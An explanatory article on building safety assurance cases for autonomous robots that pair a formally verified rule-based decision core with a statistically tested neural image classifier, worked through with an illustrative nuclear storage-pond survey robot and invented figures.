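# Assurance cases for autonomous systems with a formally verified symbolic core and tested neural components

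## What is being certified, and why does the evidence come in two kinds?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. When the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the structured safety case to the 1970s. Operators now write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and offshore platforms, and UK law requires one for nuclear sites.

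The practice suits machinery whose behaviour designers can describe in advance. It suits autonomous robots less well because they choose their own actions, and many rely on neural networks to interpret camera images. A network's behaviour comes from its training data, so there is no detailed design to check it against.

Some robots avoid part of this problem by separating decision-making from perception. A program made of explicit rules makes the decisions, and engineers can verify it mathematically. Neural networks handle perception, and engineers can mostly only test them. The assurance case must then combine a proof and test statistics into a single argument that the robot is safe enough.

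### The robot

Dennis describes the usual arrangement in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. Sensors produce raw data, which a layer of software, often including an image classifier, reduces to predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the world such as "obstacle ahead". The classifier is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training. The predicates go to the symbolic core, the rule-based program that picks the next action, and a conventional control system then works the motors. The core rarely handles exact sensor readings. If a decision depends on a threshold, another part of the robot checks the threshold and sends the core a yes or a no.

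The symbolic core is often a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, whose beliefs, desires and intentions are ordinary data despite their psychological names. Beliefs are the statements that the program currently treats as true, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The programmer also writes plans, which are rules for what to do given certain beliefs and goals. A plan can require that certain beliefs be absent. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) describes a robot in a nuclear waste store that carries out one of its plans only if it holds neither "danger_red" nor "danger_orange", two beliefs that mark radiation at its current location.

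*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) presents a safety case for a hypothetical robot of this type. The robot surveys a storage pond, where spent reactor fuel sits in more than ten metres of water, and the safety case concentrates on the hazard of a collision with the pond's structure or contents. In a simplified version of that robot, a classifier processes the camera image and reports "obstacle ahead" or nothing. The robot's rules never command forward thrust while "obstacle ahead" is among its beliefs.

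This robot can hit a fuel rack because its rules are wrong or because its classifier is wrong. Dennis gives an example of wrong rules, in which an agent has one plan to stop for an obstacle and another to follow a path. If the programmer has given the path plan higher priority, the robot stops when it detects only an obstacle but drives on when it detects both an obstacle and a path. Two predicates allow four combinations, so checking all four will find the mistake. The classifier, on the other hand, may mistake a rack in cloudy water for open water, so that "obstacle ahead" never reaches the list of beliefs. The rules then send the robot forward exactly as written, so checking them won't find the error.

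### The argument

The definition in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) requires an assurance case to show that a system is "acceptable for its intended use" with respect to particular concerns, such as safety or security. Anderson and Dennis point out that an analysis of a robot's behaviour that leaves out the task and the location is not enough for a safety case. Certification therefore covers a particular robot doing a particular task in a particular place, such as surveying a specific pond.

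The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wants a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence, as its *Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2018) explains. Engineers usually draw this trail as a tree. The small tree below is for the pond robot and uses invented figures. A "demand" is an occasion when the safety function must work, which here means an encounter with an obstacle.

- Top claim: in this pond, the robot fails to stop short of the obstacle on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000.
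  - Claim 1: the symbolic core never commands forward thrust while it holds the belief "obstacle ahead". Evidence: a proof.
  - Claim 2: the classifier fails to report the obstacle in time on at most 5 demands in 10,000. Evidence: test results on pond images.
  - Claim 3: after forward thrust ends, the robot overruns the remaining distance on at most 3 demands in 10,000. Evidence: trials in a tank.
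  - Side-claim: a collision on a demand can come about in no other way.

The top claim follows from adding the failure rates in the lower claims. In the worst case, the failures under claims 2 and 3 never coincide, so the total is at most 8 in 10,000. Claim 1 adds nothing to this total.

A side-claim states a condition under which a step of the argument is valid. This step needs one because the three numbered claims could all be true of a robot that still collides too often. For example, the message from classifier to core might get lost, or a current might push the robot into the rack while its propellers are idle. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive where possible, meaning that the lower claims and the side-claims together guarantee the claim above them. Any remaining doubt must then be about a particular statement, which a reviewer can identify.

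They also want the case to include its defeaters, which are recorded reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. One example is that the test images came from clear water, but the robot stirs up sediment when it moves. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a trial in which the robot struck a rack while the classifier reported nothing. The developers must answer each defeater or change the robot. Recording defeaters is partly meant to counter confirmation bias, since the people who write an assurance case generally want it to succeed.

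The format above is called claims-arguments-evidence. The other common format, Goal Structuring Notation, has much the same content but calls a claim a goal, an argument step a strategy, and an item of evidence a solution. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) used Goal Structuring Notation for a wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear store. Their software writes one goal for each property checked by a verification tool and attaches the tool's result as the solution.

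In either format, a proof normally appears in the tree as an item of evidence, as *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) notes. It is drawn in the same kind of box as a test report, and the diagram does not show how different the two are.

The failure rate a system must achieve depends on the hazard. A safety integrity level (SIL) grades how dependable a safety function must be, from 1 (low) to 4 (high). UK law adds a duty to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which ONR takes to mean that the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. Equipment in ONR's least demanding safety class may fail on 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands, and equipment in its most demanding class on 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

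### What a proof covers and what a test covers

A test samples what a system can do. Model checking, the usual way to verify a symbolic core, goes through every execution that a model of the system allows, as Abeywickrama and colleagues put it. For the pond robot, this includes sequences of predicates that may never occur in the pond. The result therefore doesn't depend on how often the robot meets obstacles or how cloudy the water is.

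*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a tool for building assurance cases from mixed evidence, makes the contrast exact by fitting both kinds of evidence into one definition. Each component has a contract consisting of an assumption *A* and a guarantee *G*, and a run of the system satisfies the contract if *A* implies *G* on that run. A verification procedure takes a distribution of runs and a required confidence *c*, and returns a lower bound *p* on the probability that a run satisfies the contract. The procedure is sound if, over many repetitions, the bound is correct at least a fraction *c* of the time.

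Testing fits this definition. The tool draws runs at random from the distribution, counts the successes and computes *p* by a standard statistical method. *p* stays below 1 however many runs succeed, and it depends on the distribution and on *c*. A proof also fits the definition, but as an unusual case. If the proof checker accepts the proof, the procedure returns 1 regardless of the distribution and the confidence level.

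That 1 applies to the implication, not to the outcome people care about. Vin and colleagues prove that a car's emergency braking controller brakes with full force whenever the *measured* distance to the car in front is too short. If the sensors overestimate the distance, the property still holds, but the car may crash. Claim 1 for the pond robot likewise describes what the core does when it holds a belief, so it would be true even if the robot's classifier had failed completely.

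The test result, in turn, holds only if the robot meets the same mix of situations in use as in the tests. Engineers call the mix met in real use the operational profile. A figure from tests in clear water therefore applies only to clear water. Similarly, Vin and colleagues ran their tests in a simulator, so their bounds hold for the simulated car, and they leave the gap between simulation and road to later work.

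### Failure rate and confidence

Claim 2 states a failure rate, 5 in 10,000, and also needs a number for the assessor's confidence. The failure rate is the probability that the classifier fails on a random demand. It is a fact about the classifier and the pond, whether or not anybody knows it. Confidence is the probability the assessor gives to the claim being true, and doubt is one minus confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby explain the difference with a coin. The number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is uncertain because of chance. If a stranger supplied the coin, there is further uncertainty because the coin may not be fair.

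Combining a failure rate and an assessor's doubt into one figure does no harm for a single demand, but it is misleading over many. Suppose an assessor knows for certain that one robot's classifier misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, at random. The assessor is 99.9% sure that a second robot's classifier never misses, and gives the remaining 0.1% to the possibility that it always misses, perhaps because someone installed the wrong camera driver. On the next demand, the two robots are equally likely to collide. Over 1,000 demands, the first has about a 63% chance of at least one collision, while the second's chance is still 0.1%. One successful demand would rule out the possibility that the second classifier always misses, but no amount of testing would lower the first one's failure rate.

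An assessor can also make a weaker claim about the same system with more confidence. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, somebody who is 90% confident that a system reaches SIL 3 might, with some further modelling and assumptions, be 99% confident that it is better than SIL 2.

Proofs involve a different kind of doubt. A property such as "never commands forward thrust" has no failure rate, but an assessor may still doubt whether the model matches the program or whether the checking tool is free of bugs. If the assessor is 99% sure that the core contains no fault that could ever violate the property, the remaining 1% is the probability of imperfection. It is the probability that such a fault exists, so it does not mean that the core fails once in a hundred demands.

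The confidence level in a test report accounts only for chance variation in the sample. The assessor's confidence also depends on doubts about the testing itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby treat separately, such as whether the method of judging each outcome was sound and whether the tested software was the version that went into the robot.

### Why engineers split the system

The case for splitting the evidence goes back at least to Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013). In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, they propose verifying the choices an agent makes given its beliefs, and analysing the effects of those choices in the world separately. The choices are finite in number, but the effects typically are not. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting guarantee covers the system's decisions but not what happens outside it. In *Verifying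 Autonomous Systems*, Fisher (2021) recommends formally verifying the agent's decision-making, simulating or testing the feedback control, and trying out the whole system in practice. In this scheme, machine learning does the pattern recognition and the symbolic agent makes the decisions.

Some of the evidence comes from testing because formal proof is hard to extend to the whole system. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021) discusses an underwater robot whose neural network detects and locates obstacles. Formal methods for such networks exist, but the networks' size makes the computation very heavy, and the properties that can be proved are low-level, such as that a small change to one image leaves the answer unchanged. It is unclear how to derive a claim about collisions from such properties. It is also unclear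 what to prove, since nobody has a formal definition of "obstacle" in terms of pixels. A proof about the whole robot would also need a model of the pond, and Fisher thinks that all probabilistic models of real environments are wrong, often badly, and that nobody knows by how much.

Testing everything also has drawbacks. Fisher and colleagues cite a finding that BDI programs are harder to test than ordinary procedural programs of the same size. A priority mistake like the one in Dennis's example may show only when several events coincide. Standards also favor formal methods. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic systems, recommends them in software development at every SIL except the lowest.

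Splitting can also save a lot of testing. In the braking study, Vin and colleagues proved the property of the controller, assumed the sensor makers' accuracy guarantees held in the 35% of situations they covered, and spent all their simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours they could show that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, at 99.8% confidence. Testing without the guarantees reached 91.55% in the same time, a figure the split analysis had passed within 15 minutes. Much of the gain depends on the manufacturers' guarantees being correct. A more durable benefit may be that when engineers retrain a network, they need to retest that component but can keep the proof about the controller.

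The difficulty moves to the connections between components. Fisher and colleagues warn that the verification of one component may depend on unverified assumptions about another, and that two models in different formal languages may not describe the same robot. In the pond robot, for example, the rules treat "obstacle ahead" as meaning that something lies within stopping distance, but the people who labelled the test images may have taken it to mean that something is visible in the picture. The robot could then run into the rack even if the proof is correct and the test statistics are accurate.

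## What does a proof about the symbolic core establish?

Claim 1 in the pond robot's case is that the core never commands forward thrust while it believes an obstacle is ahead. Engineers can prove this with a program model checker, a tool that executes a program in every way it can run and checks a stated property along each run. Dennis and colleagues use Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which adapts an existing model checker for Java programs. AJPF is part of a framework called MCAPL (Model Checking Agent Programming Languages), which also contains a toolkit for writing interpreters for BDI languages in Java. Because the interpreter is a Java program, AJPF can execute the robot's own rules, so nobody has to write a separate model that might differ from them. However, checking real code is typically much slower than checking a model.

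### From property to verdict

The engineer first writes the property in temporal logic, a notation for what holds over time. `□p` means that p is true at every moment, and `◇p` means that p is true at some moment, now or later. AJPF adds operators that look up the agent's own data. `B p` is true if the agent believes p, `I p` if it intends p, and `A p` if p was the last action by which it changed its surroundings. An obvious way to write claim 1 is:

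`□(B obstacle_ahead → ¬A forward_thrust)`

This formula rejects a core that does nothing wrong. If the robot is already moving when the classifier first reports a rack, the last action is still forward thrust at the moment the belief arrives. One repair is to have the program add a belief, "commanding forward", just before it sends the command and delete it just afterwards. The core senses, picks a rule, acts and only then senses again, so no new predicate can arrive in between. The property becomes:

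`□¬(B obstacle_ahead ∧ B commanding_forward)`

AJPF can execute only Java, so the engineer next replaces the camera, the classifier and the water with a short Java program that supplies predicates. Dennis prefers a stand-in that assumes as little as possible. Every time the agent acts, the stand-in sets each predicate to true or false at random, and the checker explores every possible outcome. If the pond robot's core receives "obstacle ahead", "at waypoint" and "battery low", there are 8 combinations per cycle and 512 sequences over three cycles. Many are absurd, such as a rack that appears and disappears on alternate cycles, but they include what an erratic classifier could report.

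*Model Checking AORTA* (2015) describes how AJPF explores these possibilities. AJPF follows one choice until the run reaches an end state, then goes back to an earlier branching point and takes a different choice. If there are several agents, the order in which they act also creates branches. The checker compares states to avoid exploring the same one twice, so it can cover runs of unlimited length if the number of distinct states is finite. Alongside the program, it runs a small state machine, derived from the property, that recognises runs that violate it.

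If the search ends without finding such a run, the property is true of the program in that environment; any such run it finds is a counterexample. For the agent whose path-following plan wrongly outranks its stopping plan, the counterexample is the run in which both predicates arrive.

The search may also run out of time or memory before it finishes. Dennis reports that AJPF needed 4,906 states and 32 minutes to prove one property of a car's cruise control with four predicates, when all 16 combinations of truth values were allowed at each step. Dennis then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once, which rules out 6 of the 16 combinations. The proof then took 1,677 states and 8 minutes. Michael Fisher, interviewed by Muehlhauser in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, said that rules stay fairly readable as their number grows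 but that proof methods scale less well. Fisher therefore wants the agent to be as small as possible, with perhaps 100 or 1,000 rules.

### A guarantee about beliefs

The proof shows that the pond robot's core never issues a forward-thrust command while "obstacle ahead" is among its beliefs. This holds for every sequence of predicates that the stand-in can produce and every execution of the core's code on that sequence.

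The proof does not cover whether the belief is true. AJPF has an operator, `P p`, for facts outside the agent, but during a check the outside world is the Java stand-in. A property that uses `P obstacle_ahead` therefore concerns what the stand-in supplied and, like a property about beliefs, does not cover the actual racks in the pond.

Dennis and colleagues deliberately chose this more limited guarantee to keep the assumptions explicit. In a proof about the whole robot, the assumptions about the pond would be hidden from users and perhaps even from the modellers. They also point out that the agent often replaces a human pilot or operator, so the natural question is whether it makes the decision the human would have made with the same sensor information. A proof about the agent's beliefs bears directly on that question.

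### What can still be wrong after the proof

The most useful evidence on this comes from outside robotics. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three programs that keep data consistent across several servers, each with a machine-checked proof. The researchers read the code and specifications, simulated faulty networks and disks, and searched for more than eight months without finding an error in the protocols, the intricate part that the proofs mainly covered.

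They did find 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven were in the "shim layer", which connects the verified code to the network and the disk, and nine of these made servers crash or hang. Two were in specifications and three were in verification tools. The faulty components were typically only a few hundred lines long.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere. They contrast their result with the many known protocol bugs in unverified systems, but Jones (2017), in the mailing-list thread *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other techniques at the same cost. That objection affects whether proof is worth the money, but not where the remaining bugs were. Each of those places has a counterpart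 in the pond robot.

The proved property may be the wrong one. Fonseca and colleagues disabled one program's protection against duplicate requests by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification did not require the protection. Claim 1 has a similar gap. If the motors keep following the last command they received, a core that stops sending commands when it detects a rack satisfies claim 1 while the robot keeps moving. Claim 3, about stopping distance, does not cover this case because it applies only after thrust has ended. The case therefore needs a second property, that a core which believes an obstacle is ahead eventually either commands a stop or drops the belief.

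Even experts find it hard to match a formula to its description. Dennis and colleagues write a safety property as `□B¬bad` and explain it as meaning that the agent never believes something bad happens. Strictly, the formula requires the agent to always believe that nothing bad is happening. An agent with no belief either way, such as the pond robot whenever its classifier reports nothing, fits the description but violates the formula.

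The model of the environment may leave out something that happens. Dennis tested this by removing the cruise control code that overrode a driver who accelerated when it was unsafe. The faulty program still passed the check in the restricted environment, where drivers never do that. In a motorway simulation with a less careful driver, a monitor that compared events with the assumptions detected the violation. An unrestricted model avoids this problem but takes longer to search, and it still contains only the predicates that the engineer listed.

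An AJPF proof does not establish how quickly the core acts, because AJPF's logic cannot express deadlines. The property that the core "eventually" commands a stop holds even if the command comes ten minutes after the relevant belief arrives. Anderson and Dennis know of no program model checker that can express deadlines. They suggest a timer that triggers a default safe action if the robot takes too long.

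Dennis describes a different solution for a convoy of road vehicles. The researchers proved properties of the real agent code in AJPF, checked the timing in a separate tool on simplified versions of the agents, and combined the results mathematically. The simplified agents left out many details, including how the real ones handle unexpected messages, so the timing result depends on the simplified agents representing the real ones fairly.

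Faults in the checker are less common in the data but harder to notice. Two of the three tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found could make the tool accept incorrect programs.

Errors in the compiler or the platform can also make the robot behave differently from the verified core. Randomly generated test programs exposed six bugs in the unverified front end of CompCert, a C compiler whose main stages have a machine-checked proof. They exposed two more that arose because CompCert's formal description of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number. About six processor-years of these tests found no error in the verified optimisation stages, although similar tests found such errors in every conventional compiler tried.

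AJPF has a similar gap because it runs the rules on a special virtual machine, while the robot runs them on an ordinary one. The proof for one of the server programs also left out memory use, and code generated from the verified part crashed when a long list exhausted the stack.

The robot's shim layer is the link between the core and the learned component, and the evidence from the server programs suggests that errors are most likely there. One of those programs relied on a single network read returning a whole request, and another relied on no message being lost. The pond robot's classifier reports "obstacle ahead" or nothing, so the core cannot distinguish open water from a lost message or a crashed classifier. A safer design would have the classifier report "clear" and let the core move forward only on a recent "clear". Engineers could then prove that the core never commands forward thrust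 without a recent "clear" among its beliefs, and a broken link would stop the robot.

### Why the number is a probability of imperfection

None of these doubts provides a failure rate. Rushby explains in *What Is Assurance?* that a proof comes from examining the whole program, so it can support a statement about all executions but not about how many of them fail. Suppose the Java stand-in omitted one sequence of predicates, and the core drives forward on exactly that sequence. The robot might then fail at every tenth obstacle or never in its working life, depending on how often the sequence occurs in the pond, which the proof does not establish.

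An assessor can still give a probability of imperfection, the chance that such a fault exists. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call software "perfect" if it will never violate its critical properties, however long it runs. They prefer this word to "correct" because people judge correctness against detailed requirements that are often wrong. They suggest picturing the probability of imperfection as a frequency, the share of programs with a fault among all those that teams might have written for the same task with the same methods of development and checking. They introduced the figure so that assessors could multiply it by the failure rate of a second, separate channel, but it is also useful for a single component.

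A probability of imperfection can support claims about a system's whole lifetime, as Strigini and Wright note in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*. If the pond robot's core has a probability of imperfection of 0.01, there is at least a 99% chance that it never breaks its rule, no matter how many obstacles it meets. A failure rate would have to be about 1 in 10 million per obstacle to give the same assurance over 100,000 obstacles.

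The figure is much less impressive for a single obstacle. An assessor who doesn't know how often an imperfect core would fail can assume that it always fails. Rushby (2010) derives the resulting bound in *What Does V&V Achieve?* and calls it very crude and very conservative. Under this bound, the core could add 0.01 to the chance of a collision, ten times what the pond robot's top claim allows. Keeping the 0.01 as doubt about claim 1 is more informative than adding it to the failure rates in claims 2 and 3.

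### Defending a figure such as 0.01

An assessor could start from a list of what can go wrong. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, examines the hazards to formal verification, considers how to counter each, and proposes relative weights for them. The table below does something similar for claim 1, with invented figures.

| How claim 1 could be false despite the proof | Probability | Evidence that would support the figure |
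|---|---|---|
| The formula does not express the claim | 0.004 | Independent review, and deliberate faults that the checker must reject |
| The stand-in omits a sequence that the robot can meet | 0.002 | No restrictions on combinations, and a monitor in trials |
| The checker or interpreter has a bug that hides a violation | 0.002 | A second proof with a different tool |
| The robot's own platform executes the rules differently | 0.002 | Replay of the checker's runs on the robot's computer |

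The probabilities add up to 0.01, which is a safe upper limit even if the doubts are related. The sum leaves out timing and the link to the classifier because they aren't part of claim 1. Doubts about them count against the side-claim that a collision can't happen in any other way.

The deliberate faults in the first row come from Fonseca and colleagues, who built a tool that disables parts of a verified program to see whether verification then fails. For the pond robot, an engineer could swap the priorities of two plans or delete a condition, and check that AJPF produces a counterexample each time.

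Each row is still a judgement, and it would be hard to show that a figure should be 0.002 rather than 0.02. Two of the three server programs contained faults that made servers crash or return wrong results, a rate far above 1 in 100. Those faults were outside what the proofs covered, and the programs were tens of thousands of lines long. A figure of 0.01 therefore seems arguable for a narrow claim about a few dozen rules, but much too optimistic for the claim that "the robot's software is safe".

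The operating experience of earlier, similar systems is a second kind of support, and Strigini and Wright base claims about perfection on it. An assessor would have to examine about 300 comparable cores, and find no fault in any of them, to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are faulty. A core that has not failed yet is weaker evidence, since it may still contain a fault.

The robot's operating record is also evidence about the core. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, studies how the probability of perfection should change as a system runs without failure. Suppose an assessor starts with a 0.05 probability that the core is imperfect and thinks an imperfect core would fail on 1 demand in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, about 1,650 demands without a failure reduce that probability to 0.01. But if an imperfect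 core would fail on only 1 demand in a million, the same 1,650 successes leave the probability at almost exactly 0.05. The assessor doesn't know which failure rate is closer to the truth, so a cautious claim has to allow for faults that rarely cause failures, and testing the core then adds little to the proof.

### Keeping the proof up to date

Any such figure holds for only one version of the program. If an engineer reorders two plans, the old proof no longer applies, but the evidence box in the assurance case looks the same. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) automates updating the evidence for robots designed in RoboChart, a diagram language in which engineers draw the control software as state machines with a precise mathematical meaning.

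An engineer enters each requirement by filling in one of nine templates in restricted English. For a robot that searches for dangerous gas, one requirement reads roughly "when the stop signal occurs, the flag signal shall also be seen", where the stop signal means the robot has found gas. The software turns this into a formal assertion and checks it with FDR (for sequences and timing of events), PRISM (for probabilities) or Isabelle (for theorem proving). It then uses an identifier to find the matching claim in the assurance case and replaces the old result with the new one. It also adds failed checks to the case, so reviewers can see when a claim has lost its support.

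Yan and colleagues tried this on four robots with 12 assertions in total. Generating the assertions and attaching the results took less than 0.7 seconds per robot. The checks take longer. For a mail-delivery robot, PRISM took about 40 seconds for each of eight checks on a model with 643,972 states. Yan and colleagues used Isabelle for an underwater vehicle's safety monitor because the model contains real numbers that FDR cannot handle.

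Engineers still have to fill in the templates by hand. When a check fails, they have to look up the counterexample in the tool that ran it, since the case records only the failure. The evidence also concerns the RoboChart model, not the code on the robot. AJPF avoids this gap by running the real rules. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, an article by Antithesis, which sells software testing, argues that hand-written code is only as sound as its programmers' assumptions, even if they start from a verified specification.

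Automatic updating keeps the results current but does not strengthen the requirements. For the gas requirement, FDR checks only that the model produces no forbidden sequence of events. A robot that detects gas and then freezes produces none, so it would pass without dropping its flag. Yan and colleagues also list freedom from deadlock as a requirement for this robot, and checking that would catch the freeze.

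The mail robot's assurance case has a similar weakness. One requirement is that the probability of running out of power at any given office, away from the charger, is below 0.5. PRISM returned "true" for all eight offices, and the software attached that result to the case. The requirement would also be met if the probability were 0.125 at each office, but then the robot would always run out of power at one of them.

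## What can testing establish about the learned component?

Claim 2 in the pond robot's case is that the classifier fails to report an obstacle in time on at most 5 demands in 10,000. Engineers can't prove this, so they send the robot towards obstacles many times and count the misses.

### The bound from a clean run

Suppose the classifier misses a fraction *p* of obstacles, and the tests are *n* independent encounters from the same mix that the robot will meet in use. The chance of getting through all of them without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

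`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`

A classifier with a higher failure rate than this would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean run, so engineers can state that rate as an upper bound with 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which makes the bound roughly 3/*n*. After 3,000 encounters without a miss, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. That is too high to support claim 2, which needs about 6,000 clean encounters. A claim of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000.

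After a single miss, the engineers can still support the same claim with a longer test. They add the chance of exactly one miss, *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1), to the chance of none, and set the total to 0.05. For 3,000 encounters, the bound rises to about 1.6 in 1,000. The table gives the approximate number of encounters that supports each claim at 95% confidence.

| Misses seen | At most 1 in 1,000 | At most 5 in 10,000 | At most 1 in 10,000 |
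|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 9,500 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 12,600 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 15,500 | 78,000 |

The engineers have to fix the number of encounters in advance. If they retrain after every miss and restart the test, they get several chances to pass by luck. If ten successive versions each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000, there is a 40% chance that at least one will complete 3,000 encounters without a miss. To pass reliably without repeated attempts, a classifier must be much better than the claim states. For a 90% chance of completing 6,000 encounters without a miss, it must miss only about 1 obstacle in 57,000.

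The 95% describes the test procedure, but an assessor wants the probability that claim 2 is true, which depends on what the assessor believed before testing. An assessor who initially treated all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely would get almost the same figures as in the table. But Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that such a convenient starting point adds unjustified assumptions and can make the result dangerously optimistic when failures are rare.

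They recommend conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as being 70% sure, from the way the team built and checked the network, that it misses at most 1 obstacle in 10,000. The assessor then works out which complete set of beliefs, among all those that fit this statement, gives the worst answer. For claim 2, the worst case puts the 70% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 30% just above 5 in 10,000. After 6,000 clean encounters, the probability that claim 2 is true is:

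`0.7 × 0.9999^6000 / (0.7 × 0.9999^6000 + 0.3 × 0.9995^6000) ≈ 0.96`

An assessor who began at 30% instead of 70% would reach only 83% on the same test record. The tests therefore raise confidence considerably, but the evidence about how the team developed the network still matters.

Testing can't support a claim that the learned component is perfect, as formal verification can for the symbolic core. Zhao and colleagues divide a network's error into a part caused by imperfect training, a part caused by the limits of the chosen architecture, and a remainder that no classifier could avoid. Developers can aim to reduce the first two to zero. The remainder comes from ambiguous inputs. In cloudy enough water, a rack and a shadow can produce the same image, so even the best possible classifier will sometimes be wrong.

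### How far testing can go

The classic papers on the limits of testing date from 1993 and concern ordinary software. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who has no prior knowledge of a program and has watched it run for *t₀* hours without failure. The observer should give it a probability of *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*) of running another *t* hours without failure, so its chance of lasting another *t₀* hours is one half. The formula also applies to encounters. After 3,000 encounters without a miss, the pond robot's classifier has a 50% chance of completing the next 3,000 without a miss, and about a 3% chance of completing the next 100,000.

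Littlewood and Strigini considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An observer with no prior knowledge needs a billion hours of failure-free testing to conclude that the median time to failure is a billion hours. Fixing faults during testing improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system, the mean time to failure after 40 failures and repairs was 289 units of running time, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the mean had risen to 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times that long.

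Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission, the expected wait for a single failure is over a million years, or 114 years with 10,000 copies on test. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but also recognises that it can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

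None of this rules out claim 2, whose target is 5 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli also found that long test times shrink if a system receives inputs rarely and a computer can run the tests quickly. With one input a day in service and a tenth of a second per test, their million years of testing would take 16 months. The pond robot is closer to that situation, since an encounter may last a minute in the pond but a computer can classify stored images in moments. Collecting encounters that nobody has used before and deciding whether each answer was right take longer. Butler and Finelli also describe the difficulty of checking answers from conventional software.

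Adelard's study for ONR, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), is more pessimistic about testing. It concludes that tests can reach only a small fraction of the possible inputs and that it is very hard to show that a set of tests is complete. Testers of ordinary software concentrate on boundary values, such as the exact depth at which a program switches mode, and infer that the program behaves sensibly in between. They often can't identify these boundaries for a neural network, and researchers have found errors far from any expected edge case.

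This objection is strong against the claim that the classifier is right on every input, or on every input of some type, but weaker against a claim about its failure rate. The 3/*n* bound doesn't require inferring from one image to its neighbours, just as an opinion poll doesn't have to cover most voters. It does require the test encounters to be a random sample of the encounters in the pond, which is much harder to achieve than it looks.

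### Conditions on the tests

The bound depends on the number of independent encounters, which is easy to confuse with the number of camera images. At ten frames a second, a ten-second approach to a rack produces 100 images, so thirty approaches produce 3,000. If the classifier tends to get a whole approach right or a whole approach wrong, the engineers effectively have 30 tests, and the bound is nearly 1 in 10.

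Counting encounters removes that mistake, but the encounters in one dive still share the same water, lamps and lens. A rule of thumb from survey statistics divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of encounters per dive and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two encounters in the same dive. With 60 dives of 50 encounters and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 encounters are equivalent to about 500 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 6 in 1,000. Zhao and colleagues report a belief that such dependence matters little when failures are rare or absent, although they ask for more studies. That belief is hard to accept for the pond, where a smear on the lens could cause failures throughout a dive. A test record without failures doesn't help settle the matter, because nobody can use it to estimate the correlation between failures.

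The labels also have to be right. Suppose people label the test images by eye, and 30 racks are so faint that the labellers mark them as open water. If the classifier misses the same 30, its answers match the labels and count as correct. The team records 3,000 encounters and no misses, while the true figure is 30 misses in 3,030 encounters, or about 1 in 100. A surveyed map of the pond would expose the error, because it shows where the racks are without relying on the images. Adding more images labelled by eye would not help, because the labellers and the classifier have difficulty with the same ones.

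Labelling also limits the size of the test. Adelard points out that people use learned components for tasks that otherwise need a human, so in most applications a human has to define or review the answer to each test, which isn't practical on a large scale. Public collections of labelled images avoid this work, but somebody then has to show that the images resemble what the system will see at the pond.

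The operational profile is probably the condition engineers violate most easily. Suppose murky water accounts for 10% of encounters in use but only 1% of the tests (30 out of 3,000), because the team did most of its filming before the robot had stirred up sediment. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of racks in murky water and none in clear water. The chance that it passes all 30 murky tests is 0.95^30, or about 21%. If it does, the engineers would report a bound of 1 in 1,000. That bound would be true of the test mix, in which the classifier misses 0.01 × 0.05, or 5 in 10,000. But in the pond it misses 0.1 × 0.05, or 5 in 1,000, which is ten times what claim 2 allows.

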